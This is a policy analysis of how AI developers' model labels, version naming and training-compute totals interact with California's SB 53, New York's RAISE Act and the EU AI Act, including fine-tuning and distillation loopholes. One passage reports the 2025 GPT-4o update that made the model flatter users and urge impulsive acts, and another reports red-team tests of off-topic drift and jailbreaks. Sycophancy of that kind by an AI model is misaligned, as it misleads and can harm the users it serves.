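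California's law has no exception for experimental models, but collecting feedback as Doshi describes comes fairly close to fitting the law's exception for outsiders who mainly help to develop or evaluate a model. A company might be able to apply that exception to a few thousand invited customers, but would struggle to apply it to hundreds of millions of users.

### "Not a frontier model": GPT-4.1

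OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 and never published a system card for it. The company argued that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" because its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, released the same week, did better on many benchmarks.

This was true but selective. In *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*, OpenAI called the model "a leading model for coding" and reported that it completed 54.6 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering. GPT-4.5, released two months earlier, completed 38 percent, although it was slightly ahead on tests of general and scientific knowledge. OpenAI offered GPT-4.5 only as a "research preview" but documented it more fully than GPT-4.1, publishing the *GPT-4.5 System Card*.

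For its article *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing*, CyberScoop asked OpenAI about the missing report on GPT-4.1. A spokesperson cited two company documents. The Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on severe risks, concentrates on releases with a plausible chance of reaching a new capability threshold, and a 2023 blog post was about prioritising models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The White House promise had much the same limit. OpenAI could therefore skip the report without breaking the wording, as long as it also decided where the frontier lay.

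Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, accepted that people could disagree about whether fine-tuned models need testing, but objected that OpenAI had backed away from an earlier commitment without clearly saying so. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-4.1 Is a Mini Upgrade* (2025), found no mention of safety in the launch. He thought this model added very little risk, given what was already on the market, but disliked the precedent.

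Tests by SplxAI, a company that checks AI systems for weaknesses, gave some reason to want a report on GPT-4.1. SplxAI built a financial-advice chatbot on both GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, using the same safety instructions, and ran more than 1,000 simulated conversations. GPT-4.1 was three times as likely to stray off topic or allow intentional misuse. SplxAI got better results after spending four to five hours writing new instructions, so part of the problem was that the old ones did not suit the new model. Still, a business that replaced GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 would have had no warning from OpenAI, which was marketing the new model as an improvement.

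OpenAI put GPT-4.1 into ChatGPT in May and published some of its safety scores on a new web page, the Safety Evaluations Hub. eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand* (2025) lists them. GPT-4.1 scored 0.96 against human-written jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules), but only 0.23 on a harder academic set. The model has no system card, and part of what one would have contained came a month late. OpenAI could evidently produce these scores without much trouble, so the effort of testing is a weak excuse for publishing none in April.

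Under California's SB 53, this decision would not have been OpenAI's to make, because the law defines a frontier model by its training compute, not by whether its developer sells a better one.

### The update with no new name

OpenAI also changed models without renaming them. When it launched GPT-4.1 for developers, it said it had already been adding many of the same improvements to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT.

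An update on 24 and 25 April 2025 made GPT-4o noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI had expected the update to be "fairly subtle" and had not announced it. The company began withdrawing it on 28 April and explained what had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

By then OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, each with new post-training. It had run safety checks on updates but had written public system cards only for "big new launches". The checks on the April update had gone well, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and it released the update anyway. A new training signal that rewarded responses users had given a thumbs-up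 probably contributed to the sycophancy.

Nothing suggests that OpenAI kept the old name to avoid scrutiny. The company tested the update, missed the problem and withdrew it within days. Frequent updating is also a better excuse here than in the other cases, because requiring a full system card for every adjustment would delay fixes as well as mistakes. But the case shows that a developer can misjudge which updates are small. OpenAI reached the same conclusion and promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

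The state laws might not have helped much even if they had been in force. A developer would have had to decide whether the update was substantial, and even if it was, the risk summaries in a transparency report cover catastrophes rather than flattery. The EU's Code of Practice comes closer to covering such a case, because signatories have to take account of changes in a model's behavioural tendencies as well as its capabilities.

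### Incremental versions and shorter reports

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025, three months after Opus 4, and gave a much more precise reason for doing less testing. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules on testing and safeguards, requires a comprehensive assessment when a model is "notably more capable" than the last one that had such an assessment. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) gives two criteria, either of which is enough. The model improves on automated tests in risky domains by at least as much as a fourfold increase in effective compute would produce, or six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements have accumulated. Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra computation.

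Anthropic judged that Opus 4.1 met neither condition, so new evaluations under the policy were "not required". It voluntarily ran some, all automated, and published the results with the release. It left out expert red-teaming and trials that measure how much a model helps human participants, and it did not arrange new government testing before the release.

Opus 4.1's scores fit the description of a small step. It solved 18 of 35 hacking challenges, while Opus 4 solved 16. On a set of 42 hard software problems, it solved an average of 18.4, up from 16.6. It did slightly worse than Opus 4 on several tests of AI research skills. Anthropic published no figure for effective compute, so readers can only infer from these scores that the model was well below the fourfold mark.

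The cost of full testing is a convincing explanation here, since human trials are slow and expensive and Opus 4 had gone through them in May. The policy also guards against a long series of small steps, because Anthropic compares each new model with the last one it fully assessed, however many versions have come out since. Anthropic wrote this test itself and could change it. California now lets large developers write their own tests for "substantially modified" versions, and they could change those too.

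Opus 4.1 may also have had a legal advantage in Europe, where the EU's duties began a few days before its release. If Anthropic built it on the same pre-training run as Opus 4, as its description of an "updated version" suggests, EU law treats the two as the same model, and Opus 4.1 shares Opus 4's transitional period.

OpenAI also published an addendum for GPT-5.1, in November 2025, which updated the baseline safety scores in the GPT-5 system card. A shorter document could still be as informative, because the baseline by then included tests of how models respond to users with delusions or an unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT, problems similar to those that had occurred with GPT-4o.

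Google published less safety documentation for Gemini 3.1 Pro than for Gemini 3 Pro. It released Gemini 3 Pro with a separate safety report, the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), published the same month. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed three months later. The *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) describes it as the "next iteration" of the series and as Google's most advanced model for complex tasks. Google had run the tests its safety framework requires, but Mowshowitz complained in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* (2026) that the card gave only a quick summary of them. That may be enough under California law, which requires large developers to summarise their risk assessments but sets no length.

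Anthropic's later releases show that version numbers are a poor guide to a model's capabilities. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.8 its own system card, with evaluations for biological weapons, automated AI research and hacking. It later released Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes as "an upgrade to Claude Opus 4.8" and as no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, a model already on general sale. If a developer's framework required full reports only for whole-number versions, it would cover a model like Opus 5 but not Opus 4.8 or Gemini 3.1 Pro.

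Anthropic also reported that Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did not surpass its most capable models. It reached this conclusion by testing and published it, whereas OpenAI gave a similar argument about GPT-4.1 as its reason for not publishing a system card.

### One model, two names

On 5 March 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and the much more expensive GPT-5.4 Pro. It published the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) but no card for Pro. In *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, Parv Mahajan and a co-author (2026) wrote that Pro was probably the best model in the world for several kinds of work that bear on catastrophic risk. Pro scored 89.3 percent on BrowseComp, a test of finding information online, compared with 85.9 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 84.0 for Anthropic's Opus 4.6. They had noticed that GPT-5.2 Pro, released in December 2025, also lacked a card.

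Readers then persuaded them that they had misunderstood what Pro was, and they corrected the post. Pro is probably GPT-5.4 Thinking with more computation when it answers. OpenAI had described the Pro version of GPT-5 that way, saying the ordinary model uses "parallel test time compute", meaning roughly that the system works through a problem several times at once and selects the best result. If Pro is the same model as Thinking, OpenAI did document it, and sold it under a second name.

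The missing results could still matter. OpenAI tested GPT-5's Pro setting on biological risks because the extra computation can raise scores and the ordinary model was already close to a capability threshold. Mahajan and the co-author found no comparable results for GPT-5.4 Pro and could not tell whether OpenAI had any. California law may not require them, because its transparency report covers the model, and GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Pro apparently had the same weights and training compute. The Code of Practice, however, treats more computation at answering time as a possible material change.

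A developer could also use two names for the same model, selling the public a version with strong safeguards and offering approved organisations a version with fewer. The names would then reflect a difference in who may have access rather than in how the developer trained the model.

A compute threshold would treat the two versions identically, since they would share one training total, and the public version's safeguards would not take it out of the EU's systemic-risk category. The names would still matter to anyone reading safety results, because a test of the public version with its safeguards on would show only what the public can get from the model. An approved customer, or someone who stole the weights, could get more from it.

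### Labels since California's law took effect

The label "preview" no longer reliably indicates whether a model has a safety report. Google launched Gemini 3 Pro as a preview with a dedicated report. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which the company did not put on general sale, had a 244-page system card in April 2026, according to *Overview*, an online guide to it. OpenAI published a card for its GPT-5.6 preview in June.

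Grok 4.20, from Elon Musk's company xAI, is a less clear case. By March 2026 xAI was selling developers access to a "Beta", which The Decoder covered in *Grok 4.20 trails Gemini and GPT-5.4 by a wide margin*. The *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) is dated 7 April, a week before the model became generally available on Google Cloud. California requires the transparency report by the time of deployment, and selling a beta to the public is deployment. If the model was above the threshold and xAI had published nothing earlier, the report was late. But companies reissue these cards, so an earlier version may have existed. xAI had already skipped the system card for a model with an ordinary name, Grok 4, which it released in July 2025, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*.

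The most serious public accusation under California's law concerns whether OpenAI followed its own published framework, not how it labeled its models. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times that year. The framework commits OpenAI to placing each new model in a risk tier for four kinds of danger, including loss of control. The system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra assign no tiers. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance and that its older Preparedness Framework remained the basis of its safety work. The Midas Project answers that the older framework does not assess loss of control. An earlier dispute, over GPT-5.3-Codex, also concerned OpenAI's own framework.

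None of these cases shows a company using a label to escape a law. A case would show that only if the model was above the threshold, a legal duty was already in force, a required document was missing, and there was evidence that the company used the label to justify leaving it out. Google and OpenAI relied on labels in the spring of 2025, but they had no legal duty then. In 2026 the duties exist, and there are fair questions about GPT-5.4 Pro and Grok 4.20, but neither OpenAI nor xAI is on record as citing a name or label as its legal excuse.

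The 2025 cases are more useful as a warning about vague wording. The White House promise covered "major" releases beyond the state of the art, and companies decided which releases qualified. California's phrase "substantially modified" leaves them a similar choice, at least until a regulator or a court defines it. The compute total leaves less to interpretation, so a developer trying to stay under the threshold would have to change how it trains its models or dispute which operations count.

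## How training compute is added up across stages

A developer could try to avoid the duties that apply to powerful models by dividing training into stages and treating each stage as a separate model. California and the EU both prevent this when one company does all the training, because their rules add up the compute from all stages. The rules work less well when a model passes from one company to another. In both places, developers calculate the total themselves.

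### The fine-tuning loophole

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, describe a developer that has a model below the threshold and wants a more capable one. Training a larger model from scratch would exceed the threshold, so the developer continues training the existing model on general-purpose data, again using less compute than the threshold. A law that applied the threshold to each stage separately would not cover the finished model, even if the total compute were well over the threshold.

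A developer probably loses little by splitting training into stages, because pre-training and fine-tuning use the same basic operations. They differ in the amount of training, the kind of data and the effect on the model. If a law did not count fine-tuning compute, a developer could label much of its pre-training as fine-tuning.

President Biden's executive order, which was in force when Pistillo and Villalobos wrote, set a threshold of 10^26 operations without specifying whether fine-tuning counted towards it. Counting all fine-tuning would have closed this gap, but Pistillo and Villalobos were reluctant to recommend that. Fine-tuning typically took less than 1 percent of the compute used for pre-training, and many people did it. At the end of 2024, the online model library Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models alone. No regulator could follow them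 all, and most of the changes had little effect on a model's general abilities.

They proposed counting fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15 percent of the model's original training compute, whether in one round or several. They wanted the smallest amount of extra training that reliably produces a detectable improvement. In data from DeepMind's 2022 *Chinchilla* experiments on scaling, a model's error varied by about 1 percent for reasons unrelated to compute, so they looked for a fall of about 2 percent. Under the scaling law they used, error falls in proportion to compute raised to the power of 0.15, which gives:

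0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

A developer therefore needs about 14.4 percent more compute, which they rounded up to 15 percent.

The calculation is based on pre-training runs, but fine-tuning can be far more efficient. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves mention a method called UL2R, which greatly improved a language model on some tasks with 0.1 to 1 percent of the original compute. The 15 percent rule would also leave a gap just below the threshold. A developer could pre-train a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and fine-tune it with another 1.3 × 10^25, or 14.4 percent of the pre-training compute. The total would be 1.03 × 10^26, but the fine-tuning would not count, so the model would stay under the threshold.

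Tracking thousands of small changes is also less of a concern when one company makes all of them, because it knows how much compute it used in each round and can easily add up the figures.

### California's running total

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a model's training compute includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material ..." that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. The New York State Senate's text of the amended RAISE Act has the same clause.

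Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 7 × 10^25 operations, adds 2 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning, and then releases updates that take 4 × 10^24 each.

| Stage | Operations added | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 7 × 10^25 | 7.0 × 10^25 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2 × 10^25 | 9.0 × 10^25 |
| First update | 4 × 10^24 | 9.4 × 10^25 |
| Second update | 4 × 10^24 | 9.8 × 10^25 |
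| Third update | 4 × 10^24 | 1.02 × 10^26 |

The third update makes this a frontier model, although no single run used more than 7 × 10^25 operations and the update accounted for only about 4 percent of the total. The model would also qualify under Pistillo and Villalobos's rule, because the later training totals 46 percent of the original run's compute.

The third update produces a new frontier model, because no earlier version was a frontier model. The developer must therefore publish a transparency report by the time it releases the updated model. It can't argue that the update was too minor to report, because that argument applies only to modified versions of an existing frontier model.

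Some duties may begin earlier, because the law defines a frontier developer partly by how much compute a person "intends to use". A company that budgeted for all five stages from the outset may have become a frontier developer when pre-training began. A company that decided on each update only after releasing the previous one would become one when it started the third update. Developers therefore have some reason not to write down long-term training plans, though it would be hard to buy or reserve the chips without them.

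The clause covers "any" fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so the more natural reading of "other material modifications" is that the legislature considered these two material whatever their size. The phrase would then matter mainly for other kinds of changes. It still leaves a little room for a developer to argue that an update of 4 × 10^24 operations is not "material" and so should not count.

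The running total covers only the training that led to a particular version. If the developer made the three updates separately, each starting from the model with 9 × 10^25 operations, each version would have a total of 9.4 × 10^25 and none would be a frontier model. This is fair as long as the versions stay separate, because none benefits from the others' training. But the developer might then merge the three by averaging their parameters. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the merged model's total includes the compute behind all the parameters that go into it, which is 1.02 × 10^26 if the shared base is counted once. SB 53 does not mention merging, so a California developer could argue that the merged model's total is still 9.4 × 10^25.

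The EU also adds up the stages. The AI Act refers to the "cumulative" computation used for training, and a recital (an explanatory paragraph in the preamble) lists fine-tuning as part of it. Pistillo and Villalobos thought it unclear whether this meant all fine-tuning or only large amounts. Under the Commission's later guidelines, which set no minimum, a provider should generally count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities.

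That recital counts activities intended to improve the model "prior to deployment", so a provider could argue that training after release doesn't count. The Commission evidently disagrees, because it expects providers to monitor the total throughout the model's lifecycle, which includes work the same provider does after release. Since the guidelines are not binding, a provider could still take the argument to court.

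### The EU's one-third rule for other companies

Many companies further train models that others built, often ones whose weights are free to download. Under the AI Act, fine-tuning an existing model can create a new one. The Act does not specify when the company that did the fine-tuning, called a downstream modifier, becomes the new model's provider.

The European Commission treats someone who modifies a model as the provider of the modified model only if the changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It uses compute as an indicator of such a change. A modifier normally becomes the provider if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

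Training Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, a third of which is about 1.3 × 10^25. To exceed that third, a modifier would have to train the whole model on more than 5 trillion additional tokens. This would cost around $13 million at the price Pistillo and Villalobos cite, about $100 million for 10^26 operations. The European Commission acknowledged in 2025 that few modifications reached the one-third level and described the rule as mainly forward-looking. Its *General FAQ* also says modifiers become providers only in "exceptional circumstances".

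The Commission chose a fraction rather than a fixed amount because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. Training on a trillion extra tokens takes 100 times as much compute for a model with 100 times the parameters, under the formula of six operations per parameter per token. A fixed limit would therefore cover a light modification of a large model but miss a heavy modification of a small one.

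Often the modifier doesn't know how much compute the original developer used. If it can't reasonably be expected to know and can't estimate the figure, the Commission replaces the original model's compute with a legal threshold. The limit is then a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) if the original is a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^22) for any other general-purpose model.

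These fallbacks can be much stricter than the ordinary rule. Suppose the original model took 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which is below the threshold for systemic risk. A modifier that knows this figure can use up to 2 × 10^24 FLOP without becoming a provider, but one that does not know it can use only 3.3 × 10^22, about one-sixtieth as much. Modifiers therefore have good reason to ask for the figure or work it out from the model's size and training data. How strictly the EU regulates them depends partly on whether the original developer publishes those numbers.

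A modifier that becomes a provider can limit its technical documentation to the modification, and its copyright policy and public summary of training content need only cover the data it added. If it is based outside the EU, it must also appoint a representative there.

The duties are heavier if the original model had systemic risk. The Commission presumes that the modified version also has high-impact capabilities, so the modifier must notify the Commission and meet all the systemic-risk duties, including model evaluations, incident reports and cybersecurity. The guidelines limit the documentation to the modification but contain no such limit for these duties, and it would be difficult to assess the risk of only the modified part of a model.

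The rule leaves a gap just above the threshold for systemic risk. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and an unrelated company modifies it using another 2.5 × 10^24. The modified model has had 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP of training, enough to be presumed to pose systemic risk if a single company had done it all. But the second company used only 31 percent of the original compute, so it would not normally become a provider. The first company is responsible for its own model, which is below the threshold. Unless the Commission decides that the change was significant despite its size, nobody has the systemic-risk duties for the modified model. If the second company had added 3 × 10^24, or 37.5 percent, it would have become the provider of a model above the threshold.

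### A chain of modifiers

The gap grows if several companies modify the same model in turn. For example, an original model might be trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Three companies could then each add 9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is less than a third of the original compute, with each starting from the previous company's version.

| Modifier | FLOP added | Share of the first model's compute | Share of the compute in the version it received | Total afterwards |
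|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9 × 10^24 | 30% | 30% | 3.9 × 10^25 |
| Second | 9 × 10^24 | 30% | 23% | 4.8 × 10^25 |
| Third | 9 × 10^24 | 30% | 19% | 5.7 × 10^25 |

Together the three companies have added 90 percent of the original compute. The guidelines do not specify whether the "original model" for the second and third companies is the first in the chain or the version they received, but each company's addition is below a third under either reading.

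The original developer could not create such a chain by hiring three contractors, because work done on its behalf counts as its own. If another company had the three build a model for it to sell under its own name, that company would be the provider. If the three formed a consortium that put the final model on the market, the consortium's coordinator would usually be the provider, though the Commission decides such cases individually.

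The guidelines do not address whether changes by independent companies should be added together. The wording suggests that they shouldn't, since the compute used for "the modification" is compared with the original model's compute to decide whether the company that made the modification should become a provider. It would also be harsh to hold the third company responsible for a 90 percent change when it made only a third of it.

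The rule's purpose suggests the opposite. The Commission justifies the systemic-risk duties partly by saying that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk. This implies that the provider can foresee the effects of smaller modifications. But it probably couldn't foresee the combined effect of three rounds of training by companies it may never have dealt with.

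Under the current wording, all three companies would probably avoid being treated as providers. The Commission could still treat one of them as a provider, because the one-third figure is only indicative and the underlying test is whether the modification made a significant difference. Its case would be strongest against a company whose own training greatly increased the model's capabilities. A single company that made two such modifications, adding 60 percent in total, would also be in a weaker position than two independent companies, although the guidelines don't explicitly cover that case either.

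If the original developer keeps its compute secret and the modifiers can't estimate it, the limit falls to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Each addition of 9 × 10^24 is nearly three times that, so all three companies would become providers of models with systemic risk. An honest estimate could also put a modifier over the limit if it is too low. If the first modifier put the original at 2.5 × 10^25 instead of 3 × 10^25, a limit of one third would be 8.3 × 10^24, which is less than the modifier added.

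### Third-party changes under the state laws

SB 53 has no equivalent of the one-third rule. Suppose one company releases the weights of a model trained with 9.5 × 10^25 operations, and a second company trains it further with another 10^25. The total is 1.05 × 10^26, and the result appears to be a frontier model, because the counting clause refers to "a preceding foundation model" without requiring that the developer built it. But SB 53 places its duties on frontier developers, which it defines by the compute a person has used or intends to use, and neither company has used 10^26 operations.

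*More on SB 53*, a commentary written before the bill passed, concluded that companies fine-tuning someone else's model would have no obligations. A company with more than $500 million in revenue could therefore avoid becoming a large frontier developer by licensing a base model and customising it. A commenter objected that the bill's clause on counting compute includes the original training run, so a company that fine-tunes a model should also count the compute already used to train it.

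The commentary has the better argument. The counting clause determines whether a model is a frontier model, but the definition of a frontier developer adds a condition about how much compute that person used. The legislature would have had little reason to add this condition if anyone who fine-tuned a large model were counted as having used all of its training compute. If this is right, the gap is large. A company could add 9 × 10^25 operations to a model that another company had trained with 9 × 10^25, and neither company would be a frontier developer.

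The same commentary raised the opposite concern, that the original developer might have to publish a new transparency report whenever someone else substantially modified its model. With open weights, the developer might not know who had modified it. The commentary proposed a sentence ruling out this requirement, but the legislature did not add one to the final law. The concern seems exaggerated because the developer must publish the report before or when it deploys the modified version, and it does not deploy a version that someone else releases.

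New York's definition of a frontier developer is almost identical. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) advises that companies are not frontier developers if they only use, license, host or build applications on other companies' models. The list leaves out the difficult case, a company that retrains another company's model.

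New York's law deals with training split between companies more directly than California's SB 53 does. Its definition of a "person" includes a "group of persons acting in concert", so the state could add together the compute of companies that cooperate to train a model. SB 53 does not define "person". It counts affiliates' revenue when deciding whether a developer is large, but has no similar rule for their compute. A corporate group might therefore put pre-training in one subsidiary and reinforcement learning in another, and argue that neither is a frontier developer under California law. A court might well reject such an obvious attempt to avoid the law.

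The California Legislature's earlier *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which the governor vetoed, did have a rule for third parties. It defined a "covered model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of over $10 million, created a new covered model and took on the duties of its developer. A California State Assembly committee analysis describes an earlier draft with the same compute limit but no $10 million condition.

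The bill generally called the results of lighter modifications "covered model derivatives". In its safety planning, the original developer had to test whether these derivatives posed an unreasonable risk and describe how it assessed the risks of later modifications. Responsibility for small changes stayed largely with the original developer, while a company making a large change took on its own duties.

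The limit of 3 × 10^25 operations was fixed, though a state agency could have changed it from 2027. For a model trained with just over 10^26 operations, the limit was about 30 percent of the original compute, close to the EU's third. For a model trained with 5 × 10^26, it was 6 percent, so the bill would have regulated those who modify the largest models much more strictly than the EU does.

SB 1047's fine-tuning rule applied only if the starting model was already covered. As Pistillo and Villalobos read the bill, a single developer could have pre-trained a model with less than 10^26 operations and then fine-tuned it past that total, and the fine-tuning would not have counted. SB 53 closed this apparent loophole but dropped SB 1047's rule for third parties.

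### How developers estimate the total

The EU and the states all leave developers to count their own training compute. The definition of a frontier model in California's SB 53 gives no method for estimating compute and no margin of error. The European Commission's guidelines are much more detailed, and a developer that has to follow them in Europe may well use the same method for California.

The hardware-based approach multiplies the number of chips by their running time, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieved (the utilisation rate). One of the updates in the California example might have used 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 8.1 × 10^5 seconds, a little over nine days. Each chip has a top speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second, and at half speed the total would be:

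10^4 × (8.1 × 10^5) × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.5 ≈ 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP

The number of chips and the running time should appear in the developer's records, but the utilisation rate is often less certain. If the chips had averaged 40 percent of their top speed, the total would be 3.2 × 10^24 operations. The other approach counts six operations per parameter per token. Operations count equally at any numerical precision, so a provider can't lower its total by training with less precise numbers.

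The provider may use any method if, in its best judgment, the result is accurate to within 30 percent, but it must document its assumptions and the remaining uncertainty. That margin is wide for a law with a sharp threshold. A provider that honestly estimates 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and so does not notify the Commission, might have used 1.17 × 10^25. In the California example, the same margin would put the total of 1.02 × 10^26 anywhere from about 7 × 10^25 to 1.3 × 10^26. Unless the developer keeps much more precise records, this uncertainty matters far more than small updates near the threshold.

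The Commission also lists what a provider should count when deciding whether its model reaches 10^25 FLOP.

| Counts towards the total | Need not count |
|---|---|
| All training that directly changes the model's parameters, including fine-tuning | Model evaluations and red-teaming |
| Earlier training behind any weights the provider reuses or merges | Exploratory research that helps only through lessons people learn from it |
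| Other compute that contributes to capabilities, such as generating private synthetic data | Training helper models, such as the reward models that score answers during reinforcement learning |
| | Repeating calculations to save memory |

Most of these exclusions are sensible. A provider that had to count safety tests would have a reason to do fewer of them, and nobody could say how much of a company's past research contributed to one model. The exclusion for reward models is more open to abuse. A better reward model can produce a better final model, so a provider could move some of its spending there and keep it out of the total. (The treatment of synthetic data and of teacher models in distillation raises larger problems of its own.)

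For general-purpose models without systemic risk, training compute is counted more narrowly and includes only the operations that directly contribute to updating parameters. When applying the one-third rule, a modifier of such a model should therefore leave out the compute that the original developer used to generate synthetic data, which lowers both the original total and the limit.

Providers also have to add up planned compute in advance, because the two-week period for notifying the Commission can start before training does. Suppose a provider plans to pre-train a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and has already reserved chips for another 2 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning. It should notify the Commission before pre-training starts, rather than wait until reinforcement learning takes the total over the threshold.

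### Whether anyone can check the figure

The Commission can check a provider's compute estimate by demanding information and evaluating the model. Most providers must also keep technical documentation that covers the training process. Under *Article 92* of the Act, the AI Office can evaluate a model if the information is insufficient to judge whether the provider has complied. This power is not limited to models with systemic risk, so it could cover a model that the provider estimates to be just below the threshold.

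Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can ask for access to a model's weights, its source code and the systems that host it, at any level that the provider's own employees have. It can appoint independent experts to do the work. The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

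Access to a model would settle only part of a dispute about its training compute. An expert with the weights could count the parameters but could not tell from them how many tokens the provider trained the model on, or how many rounds of training it did. To find out, the Commission would need training logs, chip records or invoices, which it would have to obtain through a request for information. It could have reason to make that request if capability tests showed that the model performed much better than its reported compute would suggest.

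A provider that fails to notify the Commission of a model above the threshold faces a fine, and the Commission can designate the model as one with systemic risk. The extra duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold, so undercounting does not lawfully delay them. But the Commission must first suspect a problem, which is harder with free and open-source models because their providers don't have to keep technical documentation unless the model has systemic risk. A provider that wrongly estimates such a model's training compute at 9 × 10^24 FLOP might think it is exempt and keep few records of the training.

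California has fewer ways to check. Its law does not require transparency reports to include training compute, so even a company that accepts that it is a frontier developer need not publish its total. The state's attorney general enforces the law and could presumably seek the figures in a lawsuit, but would need some reason to sue.

New York could collect compute totals through the disclosure statement that large frontier developers must file from 2027. The New York State Senate's text requires the statement to contain all the information that the state's new office asks for. But a company that calculates its model's training compute as 9.8 × 10^25 operations would not count itself as a large frontier developer, so it would not file and the office would receive no figure to question.

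SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to assess whether a customer intended to train a covered model, if the customer was using enough compute to do so. California and New York dropped this idea, and *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington policy research centre CSIS, notes that both states' laws impose obligations only on model developers. The check might have missed split training anyway, because none of the five stages in the California example used enough compute on its own to train a covered model, and a developer could have bought the compute for each stage from a different operator.

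A company's own staff are the people most likely to know that it has miscounted its training compute. SB 53 protects certain employees who tell the attorney general that they have reasonable cause to believe a frontier developer has broken the law. A company that has used more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer even if its own estimate is lower, so the protections still apply. An employee who is unsure of the total takes a greater risk, since the protections may not apply if the company turns out to have been below the threshold.

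## Distillation and other gains that use little counted compute

A developer can report its training compute accurately and still have a model that is much more capable than one would expect from the figure. It might have trained the model on the outputs of a larger one, used another model to write the training data, started from existing weights, or let the finished model compute for longer before answering. The legal total includes only some of the compute used in these methods.

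### A teacher above the threshold and a student below it

In distillation, a developer runs a large "teacher" model on many prompts and trains a smaller "student" to reproduce its outputs. The student can learn from the teacher's text alone, but it learns more from each token if it also gets soft labels, the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible next token. The developer usually needs access to the teacher itself to get these.

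Suppose a company with more than $500 million in revenue trains a teacher model with 2 × 10^26 operations, uses its outputs to train a student model with 2 × 10^25 operations, and releases only the student. Under California's SB 53, the teacher is a frontier model, and the company has the usual duties of a large frontier developer for an unreleased model. The student is not a frontier model because its training used only a fifth of the threshold. The company can release it without a transparency report and need not report an incident that involves only the student.

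SB 53's running total doesn't include the teacher's compute here, because the student contains none of the teacher's weights and is hard to describe as a modified teacher. If the company had instead deleted nine-tenths of the teacher's parameters and retrained the rest, the student would look much more like a modification, and its total would be 2.2 × 10^26. Two students of the same size and ability could have different legal status because of how the company made them.

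Pistillo and Villalobos call the unreleased teacher an "incognito" model. They thought the trick's success would depend on how thoroughly regulators verify compute figures and whether they look for unreleased models. Under California's law, which does cover such a teacher, the public loses information about the student, the only model it can use. Companies also distil models because small ones are cheaper to run, so a student below the threshold is not in itself evidence of avoidance.

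An unrelated company could buy outputs from a commercially available teacher model and train the same student on them. Because that company has never used 10^26 operations, it is not a frontier developer and has no duties under SB 53.

Both students are above the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and a provider would have to keep its student below that to benefit. The AI Act doesn't mention distillation, but under the European Commission's guidelines, a provider need not count the compute used to train a teacher, even if the teacher is an earlier version of the same model.

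### How much a student gains

Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation can cut the compute needed to reach a given level of capability by up to about a factor of ten. They cite Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model that learned from GPT-4 and ChatGPT and used about a tenth as much training compute as ChatGPT. TinyBERT, an older language model, was 7.5 times smaller than the model it learned from.

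Most of these examples compare the student's size or cost with the teacher's. A tenfold difference would be a tenfold saving only if the student were as good as the teacher. It is fairer to compare a distilled model with an ordinary model that performs equally well. Pistillo and Villalobos plot one such comparison, in which the best distilled models needed 60 percent less compute, a 2.5-fold saving.

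In the example, a tenfold saving would let the student, trained with 2 × 10^25 operations, match a model trained from scratch with 2 × 10^26. It would then be as capable as the teacher but fall below California's threshold. With a saving of 2.5 times, it would match a model trained from scratch with 5 × 10^25, which California does not regulate either. Most of these measurements date from 2019 to 2024 and come from models far below any legal threshold, so neither figure reliably predicts the saving for a student of this size.

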